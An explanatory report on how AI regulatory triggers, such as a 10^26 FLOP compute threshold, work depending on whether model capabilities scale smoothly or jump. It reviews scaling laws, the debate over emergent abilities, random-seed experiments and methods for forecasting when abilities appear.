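# How regulatory triggers for AI depend on whether capabilities scale smoothly or jump

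## Triggers, scaling laws and what counts as a jump

A regulatory trigger for artificial intelligence is a condition in a law or company policy that, when met, imposes an obligation. Most AI models are harmless, and no government or company has the staff to examine all of them closely, so rule-makers need a way to pick out the ones that deserve attention. A developer whose model meets the condition may have to test it for dangerous abilities before release or guard it against theft, while models that don't meet it bring few or no new obligations.

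The right place for a regulatory trigger depends on how AI abilities grow. Suppose developers keep training larger models until one can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. If the ability developed gradually, earlier models could already do parts of the work, and there was time to notice. If it appeared all at once, the previous model looked safe. Writers on AI call the first pattern smooth or continuous and the second a jump or a discontinuity. But they use these words for several different things, and a rule that works for one kind of jump may fail for another.

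### What a trigger consists of

A trigger needs a measurable quantity, a threshold, and a consequence for crossing it. Lawmakers ultimately care about the chance of serious harm, and in a few industries they set the threshold on that chance directly. Aviation regulators set a tolerable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, because they have the data and know how aircraft fail. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, explains in its *Issue Brief* why nobody can yet do the same for AI: there is no comparable record of accidents, systems may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the outcome depends on how people use them.

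Rules therefore use stand-ins for danger. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A capability threshold is based on what testers find the model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum also describes outcome-based thresholds, where a developer names a result it will not tolerate, writes out scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether the model would make one of them possible. Other rules are based on the speed of AI research or the size of the company.

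The proxies for harm that are easiest to measure tend to be the least closely related to it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an outsider can check it afterwards from the chip-hours on a bill, but compute is only loosely related to danger. Test results are more closely related, but they are available only once the model exists. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, therefore treats a compute threshold as a filter, where crossing it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove anything about the model.

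Any stand-in can catch harmless models, which costs money and causes frustration, and can also miss models that have the dangerous capability. How many models a rule misses, and how dangerous they are, depend on how the quantity in the rule relates to the capability the rule is about.

### Training compute and test scores

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. People often confuse FLOP with FLOP/s, the number of these steps a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would be its speed. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in American legislation, applies to the total, so a slow cluster of chips can also reach it but takes longer.

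Developers can work out the count on paper. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter to process one token and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

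C ≈ 6 × N × D

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. This took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, some 170 times less than 10^26. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is still a rule of thumb, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as the best split for minimizing error on a fixed compute budget. A developer who followed it would reach 10^26 FLOP with roughly 900 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens. Many developers deliberately train a smaller model on far more text because small models are cheaper to run, so two models with the same FLOP count can differ considerably in size and training data.

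Ability is harder to measure. The standard tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a settled way of marking the answers. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, warns against treating the score as the ability itself. The questions may have appeared in a model's training data, answer keys contain mistakes, and changing only the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results considerably. Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality. They treat a questionnaire as evidence about a trait, and need several questionnaires to agree before they trust any one.

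### Scaling laws predict error

The reason to expect compute to tell us anything about ability is a family of results called scaling laws: fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. During training, a language model guesses the next token over and over. If it gave probability q to the token that really came next, its loss on that token is −ln q, which is zero for a certain and correct guess and grows as the guess gets worse. The average loss over text that the model has not seen is the usual measure of error. As a function of compute it follows, to a good approximation, a power law:

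L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the error that remains however much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. A is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the error shrinks. When the rest of the error is plotted on axes where each step is a tenfold increase, the points lie close to a straight line that slopes down.

Loss falls slowly as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the formula without a floor, put α at about 0.05 when a developer uses compute efficiently. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of 11%. A loss of 2.0 would fall to about 1.78, which means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises from 14% to 17%. The gain is small, but its regularity impressed people, since some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude (a factor of ten million).

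Regular does not mean settled. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and split the error into separate parts for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor again, the second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. This fit contradicted the earlier advice. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both by about 3.2 times. They tested this with Chinchilla, which used the same compute as an older DeepMind model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad multiple-choice exam where Gopher had scored about 60%. This is slightly awkward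 for anybody who wants to regulate by compute, because models trained with the same compute can differ in ability.

Later work suggests that scaling laws are both more useful and more delicate than they had seemed. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that the laws hold even for models of four million parameters, provided that researchers tune the training settings exhaustively. They saw no law when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They caution that small errors still compound in extrapolation. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same problem with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose predictions got worse as the gap between the small runs and the large ones widened, up to a factor of 50. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the power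 law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

Even a perfect prediction of loss would not predict what a model can do, because loss averages the model's error over everything that people write, and addition or virology is a small part of that. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on how scores on particular tasks depend on loss and found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases. Small changes in the experimental setting could reverse the trend or erase it. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), choosing the score carefully does not solve the problem. Loss and ability do seem to have a stable connection, since models that reach the same loss after training on the same data tend to have the same abilities. But a rule about a dangerous ability requires knowing which abilities come with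 which loss.

### Four things a jump can be measured against

In the plainest sense, a jump happens when developers use more compute to train increasingly large models, and an ability the smaller ones lacked appears within a narrow range of sizes. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives three-digit addition as an example. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of sums right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the version with 175 billion got 80%. This meaning matters most for compute thresholds, because they apply to models based on the compute used to train them.

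Governments and companies experience AI progress over calendar time rather than along a scale of compute. Training runs are expensive and the largest ones are few, so the best available model improves in steps even when ability rises smoothly with compute. A developer that goes straight from one model to another with thirty times the compute skips all the levels in between. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in about a year and a half. If developers spent faster, the same curve would feel more abrupt to everyone who has to react to it.

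Whether a capability seems to jump also depends on how it is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of finishing the task rises from 11% to 60%, so scoring only finished tasks makes steady improvement look like a leap. Researchers dispute how many of the reported leaps in AI come from this kind of scoring. Scoring finished tasks may well be right for a regulator, since a weapon that is nine-tenths correct may not work. But it gives poor early warning, and step-by-step scores are better for that purpose.

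Finally, harm does not always follow test scores. A model may suddenly improve at a task that was never the obstacle to an attack, which changes little. It may also improve slowly at several stages of an attack, and harm then rises suddenly once it can do the last missing stage, even though no test score jumped. Harm also depends on defences, how many people have access, and whether potential attackers are interested. The history of explosives shows that tracking only one reasonable measure can miss a major change. Nuclear weapons raised the energy released per kilogram by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of earlier progress, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, but brought no clear improvement in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak.

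### Steps and breaks in trend

The 7,000 years come from a method that is worth having in full, since it puts a number on the word "jump". AI Impacts is a research group that studies how AI may develop, and for AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) it went through the history of technology looking for sudden advances. It sized each one by asking how many years the new result came ahead of schedule:

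size in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier rate per year − years since the previous value

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year when it reached 600 five years ago, and it now stands at 800, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large.

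For example, every message between Europe and North America went by ship until the first transatlantic telegraph cable opened in 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the gain in speed at 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate, one of the largest jumps in the record. But the cable took more than sixteen hours to carry one message from Queen Victoria, and it failed for good after six weeks. Messages then went by ship again until a permanent cable opened eight years after the first.

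Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which earlier trend one extends. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. Both curves are defensible readings of the same data. A claim that AI has or has not jumped therefore means very little unless it specifies the trend used as the baseline.

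All of this concerns steps, which are sudden rises in the level of something. A break in trend is a lasting change in pace, and it can happen without a step. Land speed records, measured against a single straight trend, never jumped by more than ten years' progress at once, but their pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived. Sometimes a step and a break in trend coincide, as when a new ceramic in 1987 put the record temperature for superconductivity (the loss of all electrical resistance) 140 years ahead of the previous trend. The record then climbed by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

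After a step, the dangerous ability already exists, so a trigger is useful only if it responds to earlier warning signs. After a break in trend, the warning signs still appear in the same order, but with less time between them. A reporting rule with a six-month deadline may therefore work well at the old pace and be useless at the new one. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* makes a related distinction between discontinuous progress and very fast growth, which people in AI safety have often confused.

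### Continuity is not predictability

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, argue that a large model's overall loss can improve smoothly and predictably while its particular abilities remain hard to foresee. Both can be true because the loss is an average over everything the model does. Any single task is a tiny part of that average, so performance on the task can change quickly while the average barely changes.

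A capability can also surprise people without jumping. A language model accepts any input, so an ability can exist for some time before anyone thinks to ask for it. The ability may have grown smoothly from model to model, but its rise can still be completely unforeseen if nobody had written a test to measure it.

A jump can also be foreseen. The investors behind the Atlantic cable formed their company in 1856 and spent two years publicly trying to lay it. Anyone who followed the project knew that message speed was about to leap, although the date was uncertain. The atomic bomb was much harder to foresee. Katja Grace recalls in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that a few years before the bomb's first use, not even physicists generally thought such a weapon possible. Both jumps equaled more than a thousand years of progress at the previous rate. Grace suggests forecasting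 with measures that do not change abruptly, which is sound advice for people who design triggers, provided that the smooth measure is still related to the danger.

### A two-curve model

A small piece of arithmetic makes these distinctions concrete. Let p be the probability that a model succeeds at some dangerous task, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of its training compute, so that x = 26 means 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that

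p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 26)))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that starts near zero, passes 50% at 10^26 FLOP and levels off near 100%. The number k sets its steepness, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 4.4/k orders of magnitude of compute. In the gradual curve, k is about 2.2 and the climb takes two orders of magnitude, from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. In the steep curve, k is about 22 and the climb takes a fifth of an order of magnitude, a 1.6-fold increase in compute.

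| Training compute (FLOP) | Success, gradual curve | Success, steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 10% | about 3 in 10 billion |
| 10^25.5 | 25% | 0.002% |
| 10^25.9 | 45% | 10% |
| 10^26 | 50% | 50% |
| 10^26.1 | 55% | 90% |
| 10^26.5 | 75% | 99.998% |
| 10^27 | 90% | practically 100% |

Some evidence supports using an S-shaped curve. Kearns cites Owen (2024), who found that a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of compute described benchmark scores most accurately. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted nearly the same equation to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips that do the computation), and the results from the second half were close to the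 extrapolation. The run covered only one stage of training, on mathematics problems, and success rates levelled off well below 100%. It doesn't show that dangerous abilities follow the same curve.

The addition scores give a rough idea of which steepness is realistic. If the two larger GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, going from 8% to 80% took about 1.1 orders of magnitude of compute, which gives a k of about 3.4. Addition, one of the standard examples of an abrupt ability, is thus much closer to the gradual curve than to the steep one. However, the estimate uses only two points, and the rise from under 1% to 8% was steeper.

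A model trained with 10^25.5 FLOP uses a third of the compute needed to reach the line. On the gradual curve, it succeeds one time in four, so a tester who makes a hundred attempts is almost certain to see a success. On the steep curve, it succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts, so the same tester has less than a 0.2% chance of seeing one and will report in good faith that the model cannot do the task. The next model, trained with three times as much compute, succeeds half the time.

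Neither curve contains a mathematical discontinuity, and both become straight lines if one plots the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)), instead of p. In principle, one could then forecast the steep curve by measuring a success rate of one in 59,000 on one model and a lower rate on a smaller model, and extending the line. Hardly anyone runs enough trials of a dangerous task to measure rates that low. The result of AI Impacts' yardstick also depends on which scale is used. Suppose models at 10^25, 10^25.5 and 10^26 FLOP come out nine months apart, which is about the historical pace. If progress is measured in percentage points and compared with the previous interval, the third model is six months ahead of schedule on the gradual curve and more than 20,000 years ahead on the steep one. If progress is measured in log-odds, the third model is exactly on schedule on both curves.

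On the gradual curve, a trigger at 10^26 FLOP falls in the middle of the slope. A model just below it succeeds nearly half the time and faces no obligations, while one just above it is hardly more dangerous and faces all of them. Lawmakers could lower the trigger to 10^25, so that no exempt model would succeed more than 10% of the time, but they would then also regulate every model in between. No threshold cleanly separates dangerous models from safe ones, though mistakes are visible and do fairly little harm, because the ability appears in weaker models long before it is reliable and officials can adjust the trigger.

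On the steep curve, the same line works very well because nearly every model it covers can do the task and nearly every model it exempts can't. This depends entirely on the curve's midpoint being at 10^26 FLOP. If the true midpoint were half an order of magnitude lower, at 10^25.5, the success rate of an exempt model at 10^25.8 FLOP would rise from 39% to 66% on the gradual curve and from 1% to 99.9% on the steep one. Midpoints do move as algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have been worth a doubling of compute about every nine months. At that rate, a line set at the midpoint would be half an order of magnitude too high fifteen months later.

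A compute threshold therefore sorts models best when the ability arrives abruptly, but that is also when lawmakers have the least evidence about where to set it. A trigger based on tests works better when the ability improves gradually. If the trigger is a 10% success rate, then with compute growing four- to fivefold a year, the gradual curve leaves 17 to 20 months before models reach 50%. The steep curve leaves about two months, less than the usual gap between one large model and the next, so the first model to reach the trigger may already succeed nearly every time.

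## Do abilities jump as models are scaled up?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether models' abilities rise gradually or steeply with scale. At first they disagreed largely about how to score a model's answers. Later experiments, in which researchers trained the same model dozens or hundreds of times, suggest that both sides had overlooked the role of chance.

### The case for jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects tasks on which small models scored at chance level and some larger model did much better. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and argues that nobody could predict such abilities by extending the trend in smaller models' scores.

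One example is three-digit addition. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, trained with 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, was the first to rise above chance, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP to do the same kind of arithmetic. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP clearly did.

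The best evidence for unpredictability in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and neither did Chinchilla. GPT-3's developers suspected the model's design was the cause and proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual one-directional design but had 540 billion parameters and was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored above chance, though anyone extrapolating from the earlier models' flat results would have predicted another failure.

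However, these curves have few points. The next smaller PaLM model had used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, so the ability appeared somewhere within an eightfold range of compute and may have improved gradually across that range. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. In one experiment, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks and helped only at about 10^23 FLOP. Another group soon got the same benefit from smaller models of a different design. Keeping a model below the scale at which an ability first appeared therefore doesn't guarantee that the model lacks that ability.

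### When only perfect answers count

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept the curves and blame the marking. They start from the scaling laws. As a model grows, its loss per token falls smoothly, so the probability p that it gives to the right token rises smoothly as well. Now suppose that researchers give credit only for a perfect answer, and that the answer is L tokens long. If the model's mistakes are independent of one another,

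exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | about 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

Both columns describe the same models, but the number of wrong tokens falls steadily while the share of perfect answers rises sharply. A short test makes the rise look even more sudden. A model that gets each token right 80% of the time produces a perfect answer about once in 87 attempts, so it will more often than not score zero on a test of 50 questions.

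Schaeffer and colleagues admit that mistakes are not really independent, but the formula's predictions held up when they tested them on the GPT-3 family. They gave the models two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Performance showed the familiar jump with size when they marked answers right or wrong, but it improved smoothly when they marked the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace to correct an answer. When they used many more questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under right-or-wrong marking. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

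Schaeffer and colleagues then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of the reported jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. The group also created apparent jumps in image classifiers that improved steadily with size. When they counted a set of images as correct only if the classifier got every image right, the larger classifiers seemed to have suddenly acquired a new ability.

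So the way a model is scored can make an ability appear to jump, but this may not explain every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may also have genuine emergent abilities.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much of a jump is due to strict marking. GPT-3's success rate on three-digit sums went from under 1% to 8% to 80% as the model grew. If a correct answer means three correct digits, and mistakes are independent, then accuracy per digit went from under 22% to 43% to 93%. This rise is gentler, but 43% to 93% is still a fast increase for a single step of model size, which suggests that strict marking explains only part of the jump.

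### Jumps that survive softer marking

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2022, when they noted that exact-match scores can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models whose accuracy was still near chance. But many of their examples of jumps were classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to match exactly.

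Multiple-choice accuracy also has a threshold, though. A model that assigns 24% probability to the right option and 26% to a wrong one on every question scores zero. If three percentage points move from the wrong option to the right one, it scores 100%. One remedy is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so it changes with every small shift. When Schaeffer and colleagues used it to rescore the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown jumps, the jumps disappeared.

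On other tests, the jumps remained even under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks scores over the course of training on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all stay flat until the model's loss drops below a certain point, then improve. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found the same on MMLU and a test of common sense in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*.

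The two sets of results concern different tasks, so both can be right. Some of the reported jumps came from how answers were scored and others did not, but nobody has gone through the whole list to determine which are which. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the dispute, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that score curves can settle it. They would call an ability emergent if a compact mechanism inside the model explains it, but nobody has looked for such a mechanism for most of the 137 abilities on the longest published list.

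A regulator may still need the strict score. Snell and colleagues point out that the measure that matters for policy may be inherently discontinuous. If one wrong step ruins a 20-step laboratory procedure, the strict score's climb from 1% to 82% shows how the danger actually grows, even though per-step accuracy gives an earlier warning.

The strict score can also make the danger look further off than it is, because an attacker may try more than once. A model that produces a perfect 20-token answer about 1% of the time has a 69% chance of producing at least one in 100 independent attempts. How much this helps the attacker depends on whether they can recognise the answer that works. Running computer code is often enough to check it, but every check on a pathogen takes time and materials.

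### The same model, trained many times

A program uses a number called the seed to randomly set a model's initial parameters and the order in which it sees its training data. Because training is expensive, scaling studies usually train each model size with only one seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens when each size is trained with hundreds of seeds.

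In the main experiment, researchers taught small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40 digits. They trained each model size with 200 different random seeds. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of runs that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and one of runs that had not, with few in between. As model size increases, performance may therefore jump with one seed and improve steadily with another.

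The share of successful runs changed much more gradually. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of learning a skill, a larger one 50% and a still larger one 80%. Over many runs, the share that succeed rises steadily with size. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only whether each one learned the skill, and will probably describe the first success as a breakthrough.

Zhao and colleagues found one real threshold. Networks with a single layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. But most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so a researcher who trained only one network at each size would have placed the threshold too high. Someone who made the same error when looking for the smallest model that could have a dangerous ability would overlook smaller models that could have it.

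Training a full language model from scratch dozens of times was too expensive, so they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values. They then retrained it with 80 random seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the runs of the half-billion-parameter version split into two groups, one scoring near 0% on MMLU and the other at least 25%, which is the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around the guessing level or above in every run.

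The split also appeared under a softer measure, the loss on MMLU answers. In a statistical test, the probability of a single cluster producing such a pattern was less than one in a thousand. By contrast, the loss on ordinary training text formed one smooth hump across the same 80 seeds. This is the strongest evidence so far against the view that jumps are only a result of how answers are scored.

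However, the unsuccessful Qwen runs mainly failed to follow the multiple-choice format. They scored below guessing because they didn't produce a valid option. The jump was real, but it was mostly in the ability to answer in the required format. This is a problem for multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge, because a small model may know a good deal before it scores any points.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied when models acquire a skill during training. They used Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. They tested five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size. In one task, the model read a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to give the next number.

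All ten runs at 160 million parameters learned this skill, as did all ten at 410 million. Some of the smaller models never did. Among the runs that learned it, the timing varied a great deal from seed to seed, although larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct number stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. Probability is a continuous score, so strict marking can't explain the jump. For most of the run, the copies are 1,000 steps apart, out of 143,000, so "abrupt" here means within about 0.7% of training.

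Baherwani and colleagues also identified what changed inside the model. A transformer has components called attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. Before the jump, the relevant heads weighted the earlier tokens about equally. Afterwards, one head put its weight on the token just before and another on the place where the sequence first occurred. The task needs both. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of a small set of heads from the later copy of the model into the earlier one, it recovered most of the missing performance. Few studies of emergence have shown such a causal link.

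They then built artificial tasks for which they already knew the right pattern. In one, each symbol depended on three neighbouring symbols in the previous row. Models learned this easily when the rows were short, but with rows of 512 symbols they made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the right symbols, the delay vanished. The difficulty was in learning which symbols to attend to, and a model's score barely moves until it has learned this.

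On this account, the loss falls smoothly because it averages over thousands of small skills, each of which appears suddenly but at a different point. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this idea worth studying, and the Pythia results support it for a few simple skills.

Hong and Hong (2025) provide weaker evidence in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*. They trained a network of only 3.6 million parameters on a small collection of Shakespeare to write text one character at a time, using five random seeds and 600 epochs, or passes through the data. Between epochs 230 and 250, several statistics of word use shifted together, and the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to about 2.5 letters, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual.

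Hong and Hong call this a phase transition, by analogy with water turning to steam. But a word counts as correct only if every letter is right, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection applies here too. The lists of the most frequent words show that the change was still under way at epoch 350. The experiment also used only one size of model, so it shows how a skill develops during training but not what happens when a developer trains a larger model.

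### How far ahead forecasts reach

Forecasts work best for abilities that models already have. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple, on models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted accuracy on twelve common benchmarks directly to training compute:

−ln Q = A / C^α

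Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as the one for perfect answers, because −ln(p^L) is L times the loss per token. The equation that Schaeffer and colleagues used to explain jumps away is therefore also useful for forecasting them. If Q is 10% at some level of compute and 20% at four times that level, the formula gives 32% at sixteen times the original level.

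Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula to training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The error was largest on a test of school mathematics, at 5.6 points. They also fitted a formula for the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, which is closer to the success rate of a patient attacker who can keep trying.

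The formula was fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, which is sensible because lower scores are noisy. It therefore describes how an ability grows after it has appeared, but can't be used to predict the point at which an ability will appear.

Lourie and colleagues' review of existing data had found much less predictability, with 28 of 46 tasks failing to improve predictably. On those 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend for a forecast. The results probably differ partly because of how well the experiments were controlled. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, where details such as the number of answer options were different. Another test seemed to have no trend only because the models were too similar in loss. Krajewski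 and colleagues trained all their models in much the same way. A developer can do that with its own models, but a regulator comparing models from several companies can't.

Forecasting an ability that no model has yet is much harder, because every score is at chance and there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way round this. They took models that failed a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them a little further on examples of that task. Fine-tuned models left chance level earlier than untouched ones, and the more examples they had seen, the earlier it happened. Snell and colleagues described the score as

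score = B + A × max(E − loss, 0)

so that it stays at the floor B until the model's loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises with slope A. They measured how E moved with the number of examples and extended that trend back to a model with only the few examples that fit in a prompt.

They fitted the trend on models with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU, the method could predict the point of emergence using models trained with 4.3 times less compute, and on school mathematics with 3.9 times less. On two other tests, the figures were only 1.9 and 2.3. With training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, these margins give between five months and a year of warning. By comparison, OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on programming problems from models with 1,000 times less compute, but those models could already solve some of the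 problems.

The fine-tuning method is hard to use for dangerous abilities because it needs training examples, often at least several hundred, and it would be unwise to compile that many worked examples of how to make a pathogen. Also, if fine-tuning makes an ability appear earlier, someone who fine-tunes a weaker model may get the ability before any model shows it without fine-tuning.

Another approach is to measure very low success rates accurately. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu and colleagues (2024) predicted a 2.4-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test to within 0.05% before they trained it. But they also found abilities that improved faster and faster as models grew, which the standard scaling law could not fit.

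Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use measurements that work even if the model never succeeds. They feed it an expert's written solution and record, for each token, the probability the model assigned to it and the confidence of the model's prediction. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when given the text before them.

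They tried this on 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and six hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. They used four of the tests to choose how to combine the measurements, then ranked the models on the other two. The ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss. In a separate experiment, they forecast accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold range of compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

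This is the most promising of the methods for early warning, though it can rank models well without predicting when one of them will cross a threshold. It also requires a solution written by an expert. If the task is dangerous, someone has to keep that solution secure, but one document is less hazardous than a training set.

### From small models to the frontier

Nobody has repeated the random-seed experiments on frontier models. Training one is so expensive that there is usually no second run to compare it with. Krajewski and colleagues trained their largest models with about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, some 2,800 times less than 10^26. The largest Pythia model in the attention study has 410 million parameters, whereas a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio would have about 900 billion. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger models and less elementary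 skills.

Luck probably matters less at the frontier. In both the Qwen and the Pythia experiments, larger models succeeded more reliably than smaller ones. Small models are also unusually sensitive to training settings. In their study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues tried many random combinations of settings and counted how many came close to the best achievable loss. At 4 million parameters 7.9% did, and at 134 million 28.1% did. These figures concern settings rather than seeds, but they also suggest that larger models train more reliably.

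In all these experiments, however, the task stayed the same while the models grew. Repeating a sequence of numbers is easy for a model with 410 million parameters but a matter of luck for one with 14 million. Regulators worry about the hardest tasks that the newest models can only just do, and on those tasks the newest models may resemble the smallest Pythia models. If so, luck will still matter as models grow, but on harder tasks. This argument seems the more convincing one, though it rests on an analogy and no experiment has tested it.

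Frontier models also go through later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which the experiments with seeds left out. Training on a task might make results more uniform across runs, as adding MMLU questions did for Qwen. Once those questions made up over 20% of the training mixture, all 80 runs of the smaller model scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. But developers don't deliberately train models in most of the abilities that regulators fear, so those abilities may be the last to become more uniform.

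### What a rule-maker may assume

A rule-maker can reasonably assume that average performance on a broad set of tasks will stay on trend through the next several-fold increase in compute, provided the developer keeps using the same training method and its current models already score clearly above chance. Individual tasks may not follow the trend. Krajewski and colleagues note that in OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4, the average result on programming problems followed a smooth curve, but performance on individual problems did not always improve with scale.

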